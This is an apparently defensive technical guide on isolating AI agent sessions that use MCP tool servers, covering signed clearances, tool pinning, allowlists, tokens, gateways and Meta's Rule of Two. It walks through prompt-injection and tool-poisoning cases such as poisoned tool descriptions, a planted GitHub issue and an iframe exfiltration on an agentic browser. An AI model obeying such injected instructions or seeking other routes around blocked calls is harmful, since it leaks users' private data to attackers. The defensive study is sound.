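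The checks prevent a server from raising its own clearance. Suppose the firm behind the PDF converter wants clearance 2. If it edits the level in an already signed document, the signature no longer matches (check 6). If it signs a new document with a key it made itself, the key is not in the trust root (check 3). If it uses the supplier key, it can sign only for level 0 (check 5). It could also copy the payroll server's genuine document to its own address. Only check 8 would stop this, but the list of addresses is optional. If the payroll document has no list, the copy passes all eight checks, and the host has to identify the server some other way. The example company should therefore make the list compulsory.

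Enclawed's stricter edition refuses a server that fails, while its open edition warns the operator and lets them continue. Both editions record the verdict in a log where each entry depends cryptographically on the previous one, so later tampering can be detected.

Google publishes no such document, and according to Metere, neither do other public servers. For Gmail, Enclawed instead supplies a bridge, a component with its own signed manifest. The bridge registers the address of Google's server, a required clearance of "internal" and a fixed list of permitted tools. The host accepts the bridge in place of a document from Google, skips the eight checks and logs the admission. Google has therefore not vouched for any part of the Gmail setup, which is the case that motivated the project. The clearance is a local decision, just as if the example company had written "1" in its own table, and the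 manifest's signature protects that decision from later alteration.

Metere reports that all 48 automated tests passed, including 20 adversarial ones. In these tests, the host admitted both valid documents, rejected 12 invalid ones at the expected checks, and refused 31 disguised tool names without sending anything over the network. The adversarial tests also exposed a fault in an earlier version, which did not tie a document to the server's address. Check 8 was added to fix this.

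A larger campaign used the language model Llama 3.2 to invent attacks. It produced 27,025 distinct tool names that were not on the permitted list and 14,378 distinct forged documents, and the host rejected them all. These totals are less informative than they look because the host compares tool names exactly and the model had no private key to sign a forgery, so thousands of attempts exercised the same few lines of code. The campaign is good evidence that odd characters or spacing do not confuse the host, but it did not test whether the people who sign the documents assign the right clearance. In a separate live test with Google's Gmail server, the host allowed a permitted tool and blocked one that was not on the list.

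The document covers only clearance, one of the three fields in a trust class, so the company has to determine integrity and effect itself. The clearance applies to the whole server, although Metere suggests adding separate levels for individual tools later. Admission does not stop a server from misbehaving within the tools it has. For example, a converter with a valid document could keep a copy of every file it receives. Metere explicitly leaves such behaviour to other safeguards.

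The scheme's place in the protocol is unsettled. Metere says it has not yet been submitted to the maintainers, although his acknowledgements refer to a numbered companion proposal. He offers two ways to deliver the document, through a fixed web address or during the opening handshake, but the July 2026 revision removed the handshake, so only the web address still works.

### When a class goes out of date

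A trust class describes a server as it was when someone examined it. In Invariant Labs' WhatsApp attack, the user approved a harmless tool and the attacker changed its description afterwards. If Metere's scheme had somehow admitted the attacker's server, it would not have detected the change, because the signed document does not cover tool descriptions. The document includes a version, but none of the eight checks compares it with the running software. A host can therefore repeat the checks before every call and get the same result after the tools have changed.

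Pinning detects changes to a tool's definition after a reviewer has approved it. The host stores a fingerprint of the approved definition and compares the fingerprints of later definitions with it. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification for the Agent Governance Toolkit, requires two fingerprints per tool, one of the description and one of the argument schema. Each is a SHA-256 hash, a short string that changes if even one character of the original changes. If either hash differs, the software must report a critical threat. This check would have exposed the poisoned update in Microsoft's scenario of the supplier-checking server.

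The draft is inconsistent about how serious such a change is. A separate component that monitors tool definitions grades description updates as "info", its lowest level, and reserves "critical" for changes such as a removed tool or a new argument type. That grading suits a programmer who wants to know whether existing calls will still work. For security, the order should be reversed, because tool poisoning works through the description.

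The two hashes also omit annotations and prompt templates. A developer could therefore switch a tool to `readOnlyHint: true` without changing either hash, and a host that skips confirmation for read-only tools would stop asking for it. Croce and South used prompt templates to steer their agent towards the bank balance. The example company should hash everything a server contributes to the context before a call, including each tool's complete catalogue entry. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, would have developers sign tool definitions. A signature would show that a change came from the developer, but the company would still have to decide whether to accept the change.

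Metere proposes combining his scheme with a monitor that records each tool the first time it appears after admission. If a tool's description is already poisoned at that point, the monitor will treat the poisoned text as normal and raise an alarm when someone repairs it. The company can avoid this by taking the stored fingerprint from the copy that the reviewer read.

Hosts also need to check tool lists for changes themselves. Under the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol, servers tell clients how long they may cache a tool list and notify them of changes only if asked. A malicious server can fail to send the notice, so the host should compare fingerprints each time it fetches the list.

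When a fingerprint changes, someone has to review the server again. At Microsoft, changes to a tool's metadata trigger a re-review. The company aims to pause high-risk actions during the review and resume them automatically after approval. It also describes graded responses, such as blocking destructive actions while still allowing reads. These let people keep working, but they offer little protection against tool poisoning if the new description has already reached the model. A safer host would keep the new description out of the model's context until the review ends.

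Suppose the outside firm updates its PDF converter, and its description now includes a request for the payee's recent payments. The fingerprint no longer matches the stored one, so the host withholds the tool. An administrator compares the old and new text, sees that a converter does not need payment records, and refuses the update. If the firm had only corrected a spelling mistake, she would approve the text and store a new fingerprint, and the class would remain 0/U/X. If the example company's own payroll developers added a tool that e-mails payslips to staff at their private addresses, the server's effect would change from W to X, even if the new definition were accurate.

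Some changes don't appear in a tool's definition. The outside firm could start keeping copies of documents, or the payroll department could let contractors fill in their own notes, which would turn a T into a U. A company can also change how it uses a server. The NSA gives the example of a simple weather server that someone sets up without restrictions and later uses to process sensitive data about people or assets at a location. To catch these changes, the company needs a written reason beside each field, a date for the next review, and a named person who hears about new suppliers, new forms and new uses. The NSA also recommends an inventory of servers with their versions and patch history, which helps with this work. The inventory also helps the company avoid the opposite mistake of leaving a server on an old, approved version after its developer has fixed a security flaw.

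## What a session may do with each tool

After the example company has admitted its mail server and recorded the class 1/U/X, it still has to decide what each session may do there. A session might need to read messages but not delete them, write to only one customer, and open one employee's mailbox but not the director's. Neither a trust class nor the kind of signed clearance Metere proposes can express these limits, because both describe a whole server. The company therefore also writes a permission record for each kind of session.

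Suppose an employee asks the agent to tell a customer when her order will arrive. The session's record could look like this:

| Server | Tools | Argument limits | Credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | `read_thread`, `send_message` | The customer's thread only, and her address as the only recipient | This employee's mailbox, for one hour |
| Customer records | `find_customer` | This customer's number only | Read-only, for one hour |
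| Payroll, payments, web search, PDF converter | None | None | None |

The host takes the thread and the customer number from what the employee selected on the screen. If the model supplied them, a sentence in an e-mail could change the limits.

### Tools

The record is a deny-by-default allowlist, so the host refuses every tool the list does not name. If the mail server's developers add a tool next month that forwards all incoming mail, the session can't call it. With a list of forbidden tools, the session could call the new tool until somebody noticed and blocked it.

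The host should apply the allowlist at two points. It should first remove unlisted tools from the catalogue, so that their descriptions never enter the context and can't poison it. It should then check every call against the list, because the model can propose an unlisted tool whose name appeared in an e-mail.

GitHub's official server shows how an agent can end up with more tools than its task needs. The documentation for version 1.4.0 (June 2026) lists 83 different tools, plus four that only the remote version offers. An operator who configures nothing gets 41 of them, including 16 that can change something, for example by deleting a file, merging a proposed change or creating a repository. An agent that summarises open bug reports needs only two, `list_issues` and `issue_read`. GitHub (2025) had already reduced the default to the most-used groups of tools in October 2025.

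Operators can narrow the set further by naming individual tools or by switching on a read-only mode, which drops every tool that can write, even one they have named. Naming a tool doesn't narrow the set if the operator has also selected a group, because the server then offers the whole group and the named tool. If an operator misspells a tool's name, the local server fails at startup.

In the Pacman attack, an allowlist with only the two issue tools would have let the agent read the planted issue but not open the private files or publish their contents. Read-only mode alone would have let the agent open the files and then leak them through any mail tool in the same session.

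### Arguments

A tool's name doesn't always show what a call will do, and having fewer tools doesn't always mean an agent can do less. In late October 2025, GitHub (2025) merged four tools for reviewing proposed changes into one, `pull_request_review_write`. Its `method` argument determines whether a call creates, submits or deletes a review. Before the merger, an operator could leave the deleting tool off the list. Allowing the merged tool also allows deletion, unless the check reads the `method` argument too.

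The recipient is the most important argument in a call to the mail server, and the host compares it with the permitted address before passing on the call. This would have stopped Invariant Labs' WhatsApp attack, which depended on a changed recipient. The check must also cover the copy and blind-copy fields, and other tools with the same effect, such as one that forwards a message or sends a calendar invitation, because agents may try another route when a call fails. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* lists this persistence among the risks of agents that nobody has attacked.

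The permitted address must come from a place that the session can't change. If the session could also edit customer records, an attacker could plant instructions to replace the customer's address with the attacker's and then send a reply, and both calls would pass.

A program can easily check arguments such as a customer number, a file path or a payment amount, but the body of an e-mail is harder to limit because it is free text. If the customer is the attacker, a list of allowed recipients won't block e-mail to her, because her address is on it.

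### Credentials and the protocol's rules

Tool lists and argument limits fail if the host has a fault or an attacker gets around it. Even then, a narrow credential still limits the session, because the server refuses requests the credential does not cover. For remote servers, the credential is usually an access token, a string that the client attaches to each request. The token carries scopes, which are named permissions such as `files:read`.

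The service decides how fine its scopes are. GitHub requires the `repo` scope both to read a file through the server and to delete one. An operator who relies on this scope has to use the tool list to allow reading without allowing deletion, because the token can't separate the two. GitHub advises using different tokens for different projects.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July 2026 revision, leaves authorization optional. Remote servers that support it should follow a set of rules based on OAuth 2.1, a standard by which a user lets one program act on an account elsewhere without giving it the password. Local servers should instead take their credentials from their environment, meaning the settings they receive at startup. A server that follows the OAuth rules, and its clients, must meet several requirements:

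- The client names the server for which it wants a token whenever it asks for one.
- The server verifies that a token was meant for it and rejects any other.
- The server never passes the client's token on to another service. If it has to call one, it obtains a separate token.

If the outside firm that runs the PDF converter tried to use a token issued for its own server on the payroll server, the payroll server would have to refuse it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) adds that tying a token to one server depends on support from the authorization server, the program that issues the tokens.

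The rules recommend, but don't require, much of what a separate session needs. Clients should request only the scopes they need, and authorization servers should issue short-lived tokens. The rules tie a token to a server but not to a session.

The procedure for choosing scopes can also produce broad tokens. When a client first connects without a token, the server should reply with the scopes the request requires. If the reply names none, the client asks for every scope the server lists as supported. Model Context Protocol's security guidance defends this fallback because a general-purpose client rarely knows which scopes it needs, and the user can decide at the consent screen. It also warns that a server may list everything up to administrator rights, and that anyone who steals the resulting token can use it for unrelated tools and data.

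Scopes also accumulate during a session. If the agent has a token for reading mail and tries to send a message, the server should refuse and name the missing scope. The client then requests a new token that covers both the old scopes and the new one. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, presents this as support for long tasks that need more privileges as they proceed. The user doesn't have to log in repeatedly, but a session that needed to send one message keeps permission to send more.

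To get a narrow token for each session, the company has to do more than the protocol specifies. The host should keep a separate list of scopes for each session, start each session with the minimum scopes, and discard its tokens when it ends. If the host kept one list per server, a new session would inherit the scopes that earlier sessions had collected. A local server usually reads its credential once, when it starts, so two sessions with different rights need two running copies of the server.

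Older servers may lack even the required checks. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, writes that the protocol launched in 2024 without an authorization framework and gained one in March 2025. The rule that clients must name the intended server followed in June. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* cites research in which the security firm Knostic found more than 1,800 servers on the public internet with no authentication switched on. The company should therefore test whether its payroll server rejects a token meant for the mail server.

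### Where a check can run

The company can place a check in the tool server, in the host, or in a gateway, which is a program between the two that inspects, blocks and logs calls. A check has access to different information in each place.

| Place | Information available to a check | Information missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tool server | The caller's credential, and the record or file that the call will actually open | Calls to other servers, and what the employee asked for |
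| Gateway | Arguments and results of all calls that pass through it, for every server | The rest of the context, which session made the call (unless the host adds this), and what a server does after receiving it |
| Host | The session, its whole context and every call it makes | Calls from other hosts, and what a server does after receiving a call |

*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* mentions an unofficial server for the e-mail service Postmark that secretly sent attackers a blind copy of every message. A recipient check in the host or gateway would not have caught this if the server added the extra address after receiving the call. Because such a check only limits what the agent can do, the company still has to vet the server.

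A gateway's main advantage is consistency. Dhamsania recommends one for any company with more than a handful of servers, because otherwise the quality of the checks depends on each server's developer. But calls can bypass the gateway, because a host usually starts a local server directly on the employee's machine, and a remote server may accept connections that don't come through the gateway. InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* argues that companies need enforcement beyond the gateway, at the earliest point they can trust.

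In the example company, the host is the natural place for limits that depend on the task, such as the customer's address. The gateway can enforce rules that apply to every session, such as a ban on deleting payroll records. The servers must check identity and access to individual records, because only they can determine what a call will open.

### A benchmark of execution control

Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, tested how much such checks achieve, and started from eight invariants, which are conditions that should hold even when the model follows an attacker's instruction:

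1. A tool's description never gives anyone permission.
2. A user's approval can't replace a missing permission.
3. The check applies to the resource the call will really open, whatever name the caller gives.
4. A permission belongs to a particular caller, who can be a delegate of the owner.
5. It covers particular actions and resources, and it can expire or be withdrawn.
6. When a call explicitly transfers stored data, the check covers both source and destination.
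7. Every refusal leaves a record of that particular attempt.
8. An approval counts once, for the request it was given for, and requests must carry valid protocol information.

Liu compared five designs on 18 scripted attacks and 25 legitimate tasks. One had no execution checks. Two used what Liu calls connection controls, such as scanning descriptions, checking who owns a resource and asking a user for approval. In one of these the simulated user approved every request, and in the other the user declined the risky ones. The remaining two designs enforced all eight invariants. HCP, Liu's own system, does so in one central program, while the other splits the checks between a gateway and the tool service. For the weaker designs, Liu reports results by type of attack instead of by invariant:

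| Design | Attacks on actions and data prevented (of 10) | Attacks on the tool catalogue prevented (of 2) | Attacks on protocol and approval state prevented (of 6) | Legitimate tasks finished (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No execution checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Connection controls, user approves | 3 | 0 | 4 | 24 |
| Connection controls, user declines | 9 | 0 | 5 | 14 |
| HCP | 10 | 2 | 6 | 25 |
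| Gateway and service | 10 | 2 | 6 | 25 |

A user who declines risky requests prevents most of the attacks but also blocks much of the ordinary work. Liu built both successful designs and wrote the attacks around the same eight conditions, so the perfect scores show that the checks work as specified, but not how well the designs would resist an attacker who looks for gaps in the specification.

Liu then removed individual checks from HCP. When HCP no longer compared a call with the caller's permissions, six more attacks succeeded. Removing the check on the real resource (condition 3) did not change the results of the 18 attacks, but in a separate test it allowed an unauthorised read when the caller named the wrong resource.

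The checks took little time. Copying a file through a real MCP server took 2.28 milliseconds without them. The gateway-and-service permission check added 0.03 to 0.10 milliseconds, and HCP added 0.26 to 0.31. ChainCaps, an existing system that restricts where a session may send data after a sensitive read, added 7.2 to 7.8 milliseconds, but it runs its analysis inside the tool server, so its figures aren't directly comparable. None of these delays would matter to a user, since one of the tested models needed 4.6 seconds for a typical request.

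Liu also ran live models on 24 tasks from AgentDojo, a test suite with simulated mail, banking, travel and messaging. Without checks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro carried out four of the attacker's goals, including a transfer of money. With either full design, it achieved none, and the checks blocked all ten calls aimed at such goals. These numbers are too small to estimate reliably how much the risk fell. GPT-6.1-Sol never attempted an attacker's goal, so its runs show only how the checks affected its ability to finish tasks. With no attack present, it finished 19 tasks without checks, 17 with HCP and 16 with the gateway design.

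Some of these failures came from limits on arguments that hardly matter for security. The permissions allowed only the writes in a model solution, so the checks refused calls with a different title, date or channel name. Liu replayed 241 refused writes from this experiment and a later one, using looser matching for date formats, city names and capital letters, and every one still failed. Ignoring capital letters can also make two different recipients look the same. The example company would do better to match the recipient exactly and allow any subject line.

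### When every call is allowed

A session can disclose private data even when every call it makes is correctly permitted. Suppose the payroll clerk has a session for answering questions about payslips, which may read payroll records and send mail to staff addresses. Anna asks about her bonus, and the agent reads her record and mails it to Ben, a colleague. The payroll server finds a valid token, the tool and the record are on the list, and Ben is a permitted recipient, so each call passes its checks.

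Liu found the same weakness with real MCP servers. Both full designs stopped the agent from writing to a file it had no permission to write to. But both let the agent read a secret and then pass it as an ordinary argument to a permitted file or web address. ChainCaps blocked these transfers, but it also blocked an unrelated note that the agent tried to send after the sensitive read.

The company could limit the clerk's session to one employee at a time, so that it could read only Anna's record and write only to Anna. For a task that needs several records and several recipients, the check on outgoing mail would have to depend on what the session had read.

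## Where to divide sessions

In the payslip session, the agent disclosed Anna's bonus through permitted calls because the session gave it access to too much. Before the company writes a permission record, it has to decide which servers and data may be in the same session. It can divide the agent's work by business domain, by the risks a session would combine, or by task.

### By business domain

Most companies already keep sales data apart from finance data, so one session per department is the easiest plan to run. Administrators can reuse existing access rights, and employees will usually know which session to open. Each department's group of servers and tools would then be a trust domain, which *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) defines as a set of servers, their tools and one policy for all of them. Communication within a domain counts as trusted,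 and communication between domains needs explicit verification.

That is a poor assumption when outsiders can write to one of the servers in the domain. A sales session at the example company would contain mail and customer records, so a stranger's e-mail could lead the agent to change a customer's address without leaving the domain. *SPIDES* (2026), a paper on controlling data flows in web-browsing agents, describes a similar attack within a single social network. An attacker uses a direct message to get the agent to copy the user's private recovery e-mail address into the user's public profile, where anyone can read it even though it never left the site.

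A departmental boundary also stays the same whatever the agent has read. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) proposes a boundary that depends on what has already been read. It is meant for financial analysts and consultants who advise competing companies and must not use one client's secrets to help another. In the model, each company's files form a dataset, and competitors' datasets form a conflict class. A new analyst may read any dataset. Once she has read one oil company's files, she may not read another oil company's, but she may still read a bank's.

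Brewer and Nash's second rule lets an analyst write to a company's dataset only if she has no access to unsanitised data from any other company. Data is unsanitised if it still reveals which company it belongs to. Suppose one analyst advises a bank and oil company A, while a colleague advises the same bank and oil company B. Without the rule, the first analyst could copy A's secrets into the bank's files and the colleague could read them there, although neither had opened a forbidden file.

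Applied to an agent, with *R* as the set of datasets that a session has read so far, the rules are:

- The session may read dataset *d* if *d* is already in *R*, or if *R* contains no dataset from the same conflict class as *d*.
- The session may write to *d* only if it may read *d* and *R* contains no dataset other than *d* (sanitised data aside).

The second rule is severe. A session that has read two companies' files can no longer write to either.

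Suppose two of the example company's customers are competitors with separately negotiated prices. The host can put their records and mail threads in one conflict class. Once the agent opens one customer's record, the host blocks access to the other's for the rest of the session. Invariant Labs' rule of one repository per session works the same way, with all repositories in one conflict class.

A host can discard a session and start another with an empty history, whereas an analyst can't forget what she has read. So the company needs only a second session to serve the second customer, as long as nothing carries over from the first. The employee who reads the output of both sessions will still know both customers' prices.

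The Chinese wall protects confidentiality but does not separate text by who wrote it, so a session that has read only one customer's data can still follow an instruction in that customer's e-mail.

### By risk

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) divides sessions by the combination of properties that makes prompt injection most harmful. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta and on a guideline for Chromium browser programmers. According to Willison (2025, in *Chromium Docs*), the guideline dates from 2019 and limits programmers to combining at most two of three things: untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

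Meta's version concerns three properties of an agent:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session. If a task needs all three and the agent can't start a new session with a fresh context, Meta says the agent should not work autonomously. At a minimum, a human has to approve its actions, or the operator needs another reliable way to validate them.

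The rule assumes that some injections will succeed, and there is good evidence for this. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) summarises a test from October 2025 in which researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. They adapted their attacks to each defence and broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

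Meta explains the rule with an e-mail agent. A spam message tells the agent to collect private mail from the inbox and forward it to the attacker. This attack needs A to get the instruction in, B to reach the mail and C to send it out, so the developer can stop it by removing any one of them:

| Properties kept | What the e-mail agent may do | Meta's second example |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Read all mail, but send only to trusted recipients or after a human has checked the draft | A travel assistant that searches the web and holds the user's details, but asks before it books or pays and doesn't open web addresses it has composed itself |
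| A and C | Read and send freely in a test environment that contains no sensitive data | A research assistant that fills in forms on any website, in an isolated browser with no logged-in accounts |
| B and C | Use the inbox and send mail, but read only messages from trusted senders | A coding agent that changes a company's internal systems, but reads only data that has passed a filter on its authors |

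The example company can work out most of this from its trust classes. A session has property A if any of its servers has integrity U, and property C if any server has effect W or X. A clearance of 1 or 2 usually indicates property B, because the company's servers with those clearances also hold data at that level.

A session may change from one pair of properties to another, but Meta's example switches in only one direction. The agent starts with A and C, so it can use the internet but has no access to internal systems. The host disables communication before the agent opens an internal system, so the session then has A and B. For example, an employee might ask the agent to find out about a postal strike in Norway and list the customers whose orders it affects. The host would let the agent search the web, then close web search before opening the customer records.

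The session can't switch back to browsing, because its context contains customer data and the next search query could leak some of it. The context also still contains text from the web, so the session keeps property A even though it can no longer browse. Meta mentions only communication in this example, but property C also covers changes to data, so the host should also disable the tools that edit customer records. Otherwise, the agent could still follow instructions from a web page and alter those records.

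Willison welcomed the rule because the lethal trifecta covers only data theft, while Meta's property C also includes harmful changes. But he objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every combination of two properties "safe". An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to anything private. He added that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

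Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system, whether or not it is private. An agent without B may freely write to and communicate with other systems only if they do not matter for the user's security, as in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label on the diagram from "safe" to "lower risk".

Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it makes the result depend on what the operator counts as sensitive. Suppose the example company let an agent read customers' e-mail and edit the opening hours on its website. The hours are public, so an administrator who took B to mean private data would count only two of the three properties and let the agent work unattended. A stranger could then send an e-mail that made the agent announce that the company had closed permanently. On Ayzenberg's reading, the website is a sensitive system, so the session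 has all three properties. The company should therefore consider what a wrong change would do, as well as who may see the data, when deciding whether a session has property B.

The rule also does not address harm that involves no attacker. Meta says the rule does not cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and calls it a supplement to least privilege (giving a program only the access it needs). The payslip session satisfied the rule because it had B and C but no text from outsiders, but it still sent Anna's bonus to Ben.

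### By task

Web browsers with a built-in agent need more boundaries than a company with six servers, because a user may be logged in to dozens of sites. Ordinary browsers separate sites with the same-origin policy. An origin is the combination of a page's protocol, host name and port number. A script from one origin can't read data that belongs to another, so a script on a malicious page can't read a bank statement open in another tab.

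An agent can get around the same-origin policy by reading one site, keeping the content in its context and typing it into another site. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, tested five agentic browsers and six language models and found such transfers both under attack and in ordinary use. In one scenario without an attacker, a page contains an embedded frame that shows another site. The user asks the agent to write a summary of the page in a text box on that page, and the agent includes what it read in the frame.

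Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, examined seven products at the University of Washington. They built test websites, put the same kinds of request to each agent by hand in January and February 2026, and recorded what the agent could read and do. They tested ChatGPT Atlas both with and without its Agent Mode:

| Browser agent | Reads embedded frames from other origins | Reads tabs from other origins |
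|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With the user's permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory |
| ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode | Yes | No |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With the user's permission |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With the user's permission |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No |

The makers disagreed on where the boundary should be. Edge kept its agent out of every embedded frame but let it read other tabs freely, while Comet let its agent read embedded frames from other origins but not tabs from other origins. Some of these limits are built into the software, and others may only be tendencies of the model that a better-worded attack could overcome. The tests did not always show which kind a limit was.

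Roesner and Kohlbrenner also demonstrated a theft of private data on Atlas in Agent Mode. The user opens the attacker's page, which embeds a frame from a site with private data, and asks the agent for a summary. The page contains instructions for the agent to include the frame's content and enter the summary in a form, which then submits itself to the attacker. The attack works only if the private site allows other pages to embed it and its login works inside the frame. They note that the attack can also run the other way, with a malicious advertisement in a frame attacking the page around it. OpenAI declined their report because it did not contain a complete prompt injection attack. It is therefore unclear how easily a stranger could carry out the theft, but the boundary between the two sites still depended entirely on the agent's resistance to injection.

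Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) advises developers to extend the same-origin policy to agents. Wang and colleagues did this with SOPGuard, which asks the user to confirm before the agent writes data from one origin into another. It eliminated violations in their benchmark and increased running time by 2.07% to 5.79%. But *SPIDES* points out that some transfers between origins don't need approval and some within a single origin are unsafe. SOPGuard would ask the user to confirm a harmless copy from one site to another, but it would not stop the agent from publishing the recovery address, because the message, the address and the profile all share an origin.

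Google chose to draw the boundary around the task. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, gives the example of an agent that collects ingredients from a recipe site and fills a shopping cart on another. The agent needs both sites, but it has no use for the user's bank. Chrome's design, called Agent Origin Sets, gives each session two lists:

- Read-only origins, from which the model may receive content.
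- Read-writable origins, on which the agent may also click and type.

The recipe site would be on the first list and the shop on the second. The browser does not pass the model the content of any frame whose origin is on neither list. A compromised agent could still type something from the recipe site into the shop, but it could not fetch a bank statement or post to a social network.

The planning model may propose new origins, and a separate gating function decides whether they are relevant. That function receives no web content, so a malicious page can't insert instructions into it directly. Because a URL can contain private data, Chrome also checks URLs that the model has composed and allows only known, public ones. For tools other than websites, the design similarly separates calls that read from calls that write.

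In December 2025 Parker wrote that Google's initial version tracked only the read-writable set, and that Google would tune the system once it saw how the limits affected users' tasks. With a single set, the browser can't let the agent read the recipe site without also letting it type there. In *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026) wrote in August that Chrome limits an agent to origins strictly relevant to its task, but did not mention separate sets for reading and writing.

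Roesner and Kohlbrenner find it unclear how Chrome judges relevance and how well that judgement withstands malicious input. The gating function is not exposed to web pages, but it receives proposals from a planning model that is. If a recipe page recommended comparing prices at an attacker's shop, the planning model might propose that shop, and the gating function, which has only the user's goal to check against, could reasonably classify it as relevant to buying ingredients.

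The example company's permission records already form a task boundary. The employee's selection on the screen sets the limits, so no model has to decide what is relevant. This works for requests that begin with a selection. If the employee tells the agent to "sort out the complaint from Norway", someone has to find the right customer first. If the agent does this, the session needs broad enough access for the search.

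### The example company's three sessions

The company uses risk for its outer boundaries, because the worst outcome would be a stranger's text reaching salaries or payments. It creates three kinds of session:

| Session | Servers | Properties under the Rule of Two | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Web search, PDF converter | A and C | None, as long as no internal data enters |
| Correspondence | Mail, customer records | A, B and C | A human approves every message sent and every record changed |
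| Finance | Payroll, payments | B and C | None under the rule, though the company's usual checks on payments still apply |

The Research session can use any website because the only private data it could leak is what the employee types. If an employee pastes in a customer's complaint, for example, the next search may disclose it. Meta's research assistant has the same weakness, and Meta advises telling users how the agent might share their data. The converter in this session may receive only public documents. To turn an invoice into a PDF, the company has to pass the invoice from another session through a controlled exchange and approve its release to the outside firm.

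The correspondence session breaks the Rule of Two however the company groups its servers, because the mail server alone has all three properties. Human approval makes the session acceptable, since between approvals the agent can read strangers' messages and internal data but can't act on either. The person who approves a message has to see the full text and every recipient, which the user in the WhatsApp demonstration did not. Meta warns that users may still confirm without looking, so a permission record for one customer's thread is useful for limiting what a careless approval can release.

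Finance sessions depend on keeping outsiders' text out. If the agent reads an outsider's text in a payroll notes field, the session has all three properties and nobody is checking the agent's actions. The company can have the payroll server omit notes fields from what it returns to the agent. For payslip questions, the company also limits each session to one employee.

With all six servers in one session, something that any server returns can reach any of the other five, which makes 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs. The order matters because a web page that steers a payroll call and a salary that ends up in a web search are different failures. In three sessions of two servers each, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 pairs remain. For sessions with *n*₁, *n*₂, … servers, the general formula is

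*n*₁(*n*₁ − 1) + *n*₂(*n*₂ − 1) + …

The drop from 30 to 6 paths does not measure the change in risk. The company would also have six paths if it put web search with payroll, the converter with payments, and mail with customer records, but then instructions on any web page could influence a call that reads salaries. The formula also ignores risks within a single server. Six sessions with one server each would count as zero paths, yet a stranger's e-mail could still lead the agent to forward a contract from the same mailbox.

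### What a boundary has to separate

Acharya and Gupta define the goal of such a boundary as context isolation. What an agent knows from one server must not influence its behaviour towards another unless a policy explicitly permits it. They express this as

*K*(*a*, *s*ᵢ) ∩ input(call to a tool on *s*ⱼ) = ∅ for all *i* ≠ *j*,

where *K*(*a*, *s*ᵢ) is the information that agent *a* holds from server *s*ᵢ. In other words, a call to one server may contain nothing that the agent learned from a different one. At the example company, the policy would permit the six pairs within sessions and forbid the other 24.

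The formula is weaker than the definition in words. Suppose all six servers share a session and text on a web page leads the agent to delete a customer record. The call contains only a customer number, which came from the customer records server. Because the call contains nothing from the web page, it is not a violation under the formula, even though the page caused the deletion.

A program could detect such influence inside a shared context only by following each piece of text through the model's reasoning. Acharya and Gupta propose this kind of tracking as part of MCPShield, a larger design that they have not built or tested, but they concede that fine-grained tracking is intractable because of the way language models transform data. Separate sessions avoid the problem, because text that never enters a context can't influence the calls that the model proposes from that context.

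A weaker form of separation gives each server its own namespace within one context. The host might add a prefix to tool names, so that `payroll.find` and `converter.find` can't be confused. Krakauer and Schaad (2026), in *Where Does MCP Security End?*, report that namespaces did not isolate servers in a company's file-transfer product. They also tried wrapping content in markers showing its source, which failed because the MCP specification has no way to carry or recognise such markers. Their evidence is a single case in which they took part, and they give no measurements. But the namespace result is what one would expect, since a prefix helps the host send a call to the right server but does not stop the model from reading every server's text.

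A new context is not enough either if the sessions still share something that can carry text or authority between them. The company has to separate six things:

- **Context.** Each session starts empty, and the host loads only the tool descriptions from that session's own servers. A subagent that receives a copy of the whole conversation is in the same session, whatever the product calls it.
- **Memory.** Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Atlas, outside Agent Mode, apparently could not read several tabs at once but suggested combining them through its chat history. Shared memory could carry a stranger's instruction from Correspondence into Finance in the same way. Acharya and Gupta intend context isolation to cover poisoned memory, but they list long-term memory as one of two kinds of attack, out of 23, that MCPShield leaves open.
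- **Credentials.** Each session needs its own tokens, and browser logins count as credentials too. If Research runs in the employee's usual browser, it may be able to open the payroll website without any payroll tool on its list.
- **Files.** A common download folder lets Research save a web page that Finance later opens. Temporary folders and the clipboard can do the same.
- **Caches.** A host may store tool results so that it needn't repeat a call. If it looks them up by tool name and arguments alone, one session can receive a record that another session fetched with broader rights. The host should include the session in the lookup, and run a separate copy of any local server that keeps data between calls.
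- **Network.** A local payroll server with an open internet connection gives Finance an outward channel that appears in no tool list. Two sessions on one machine may also be able to reach each other's servers directly. The company therefore needs network rules for each session as well as tool lists.

### Session modes in current products

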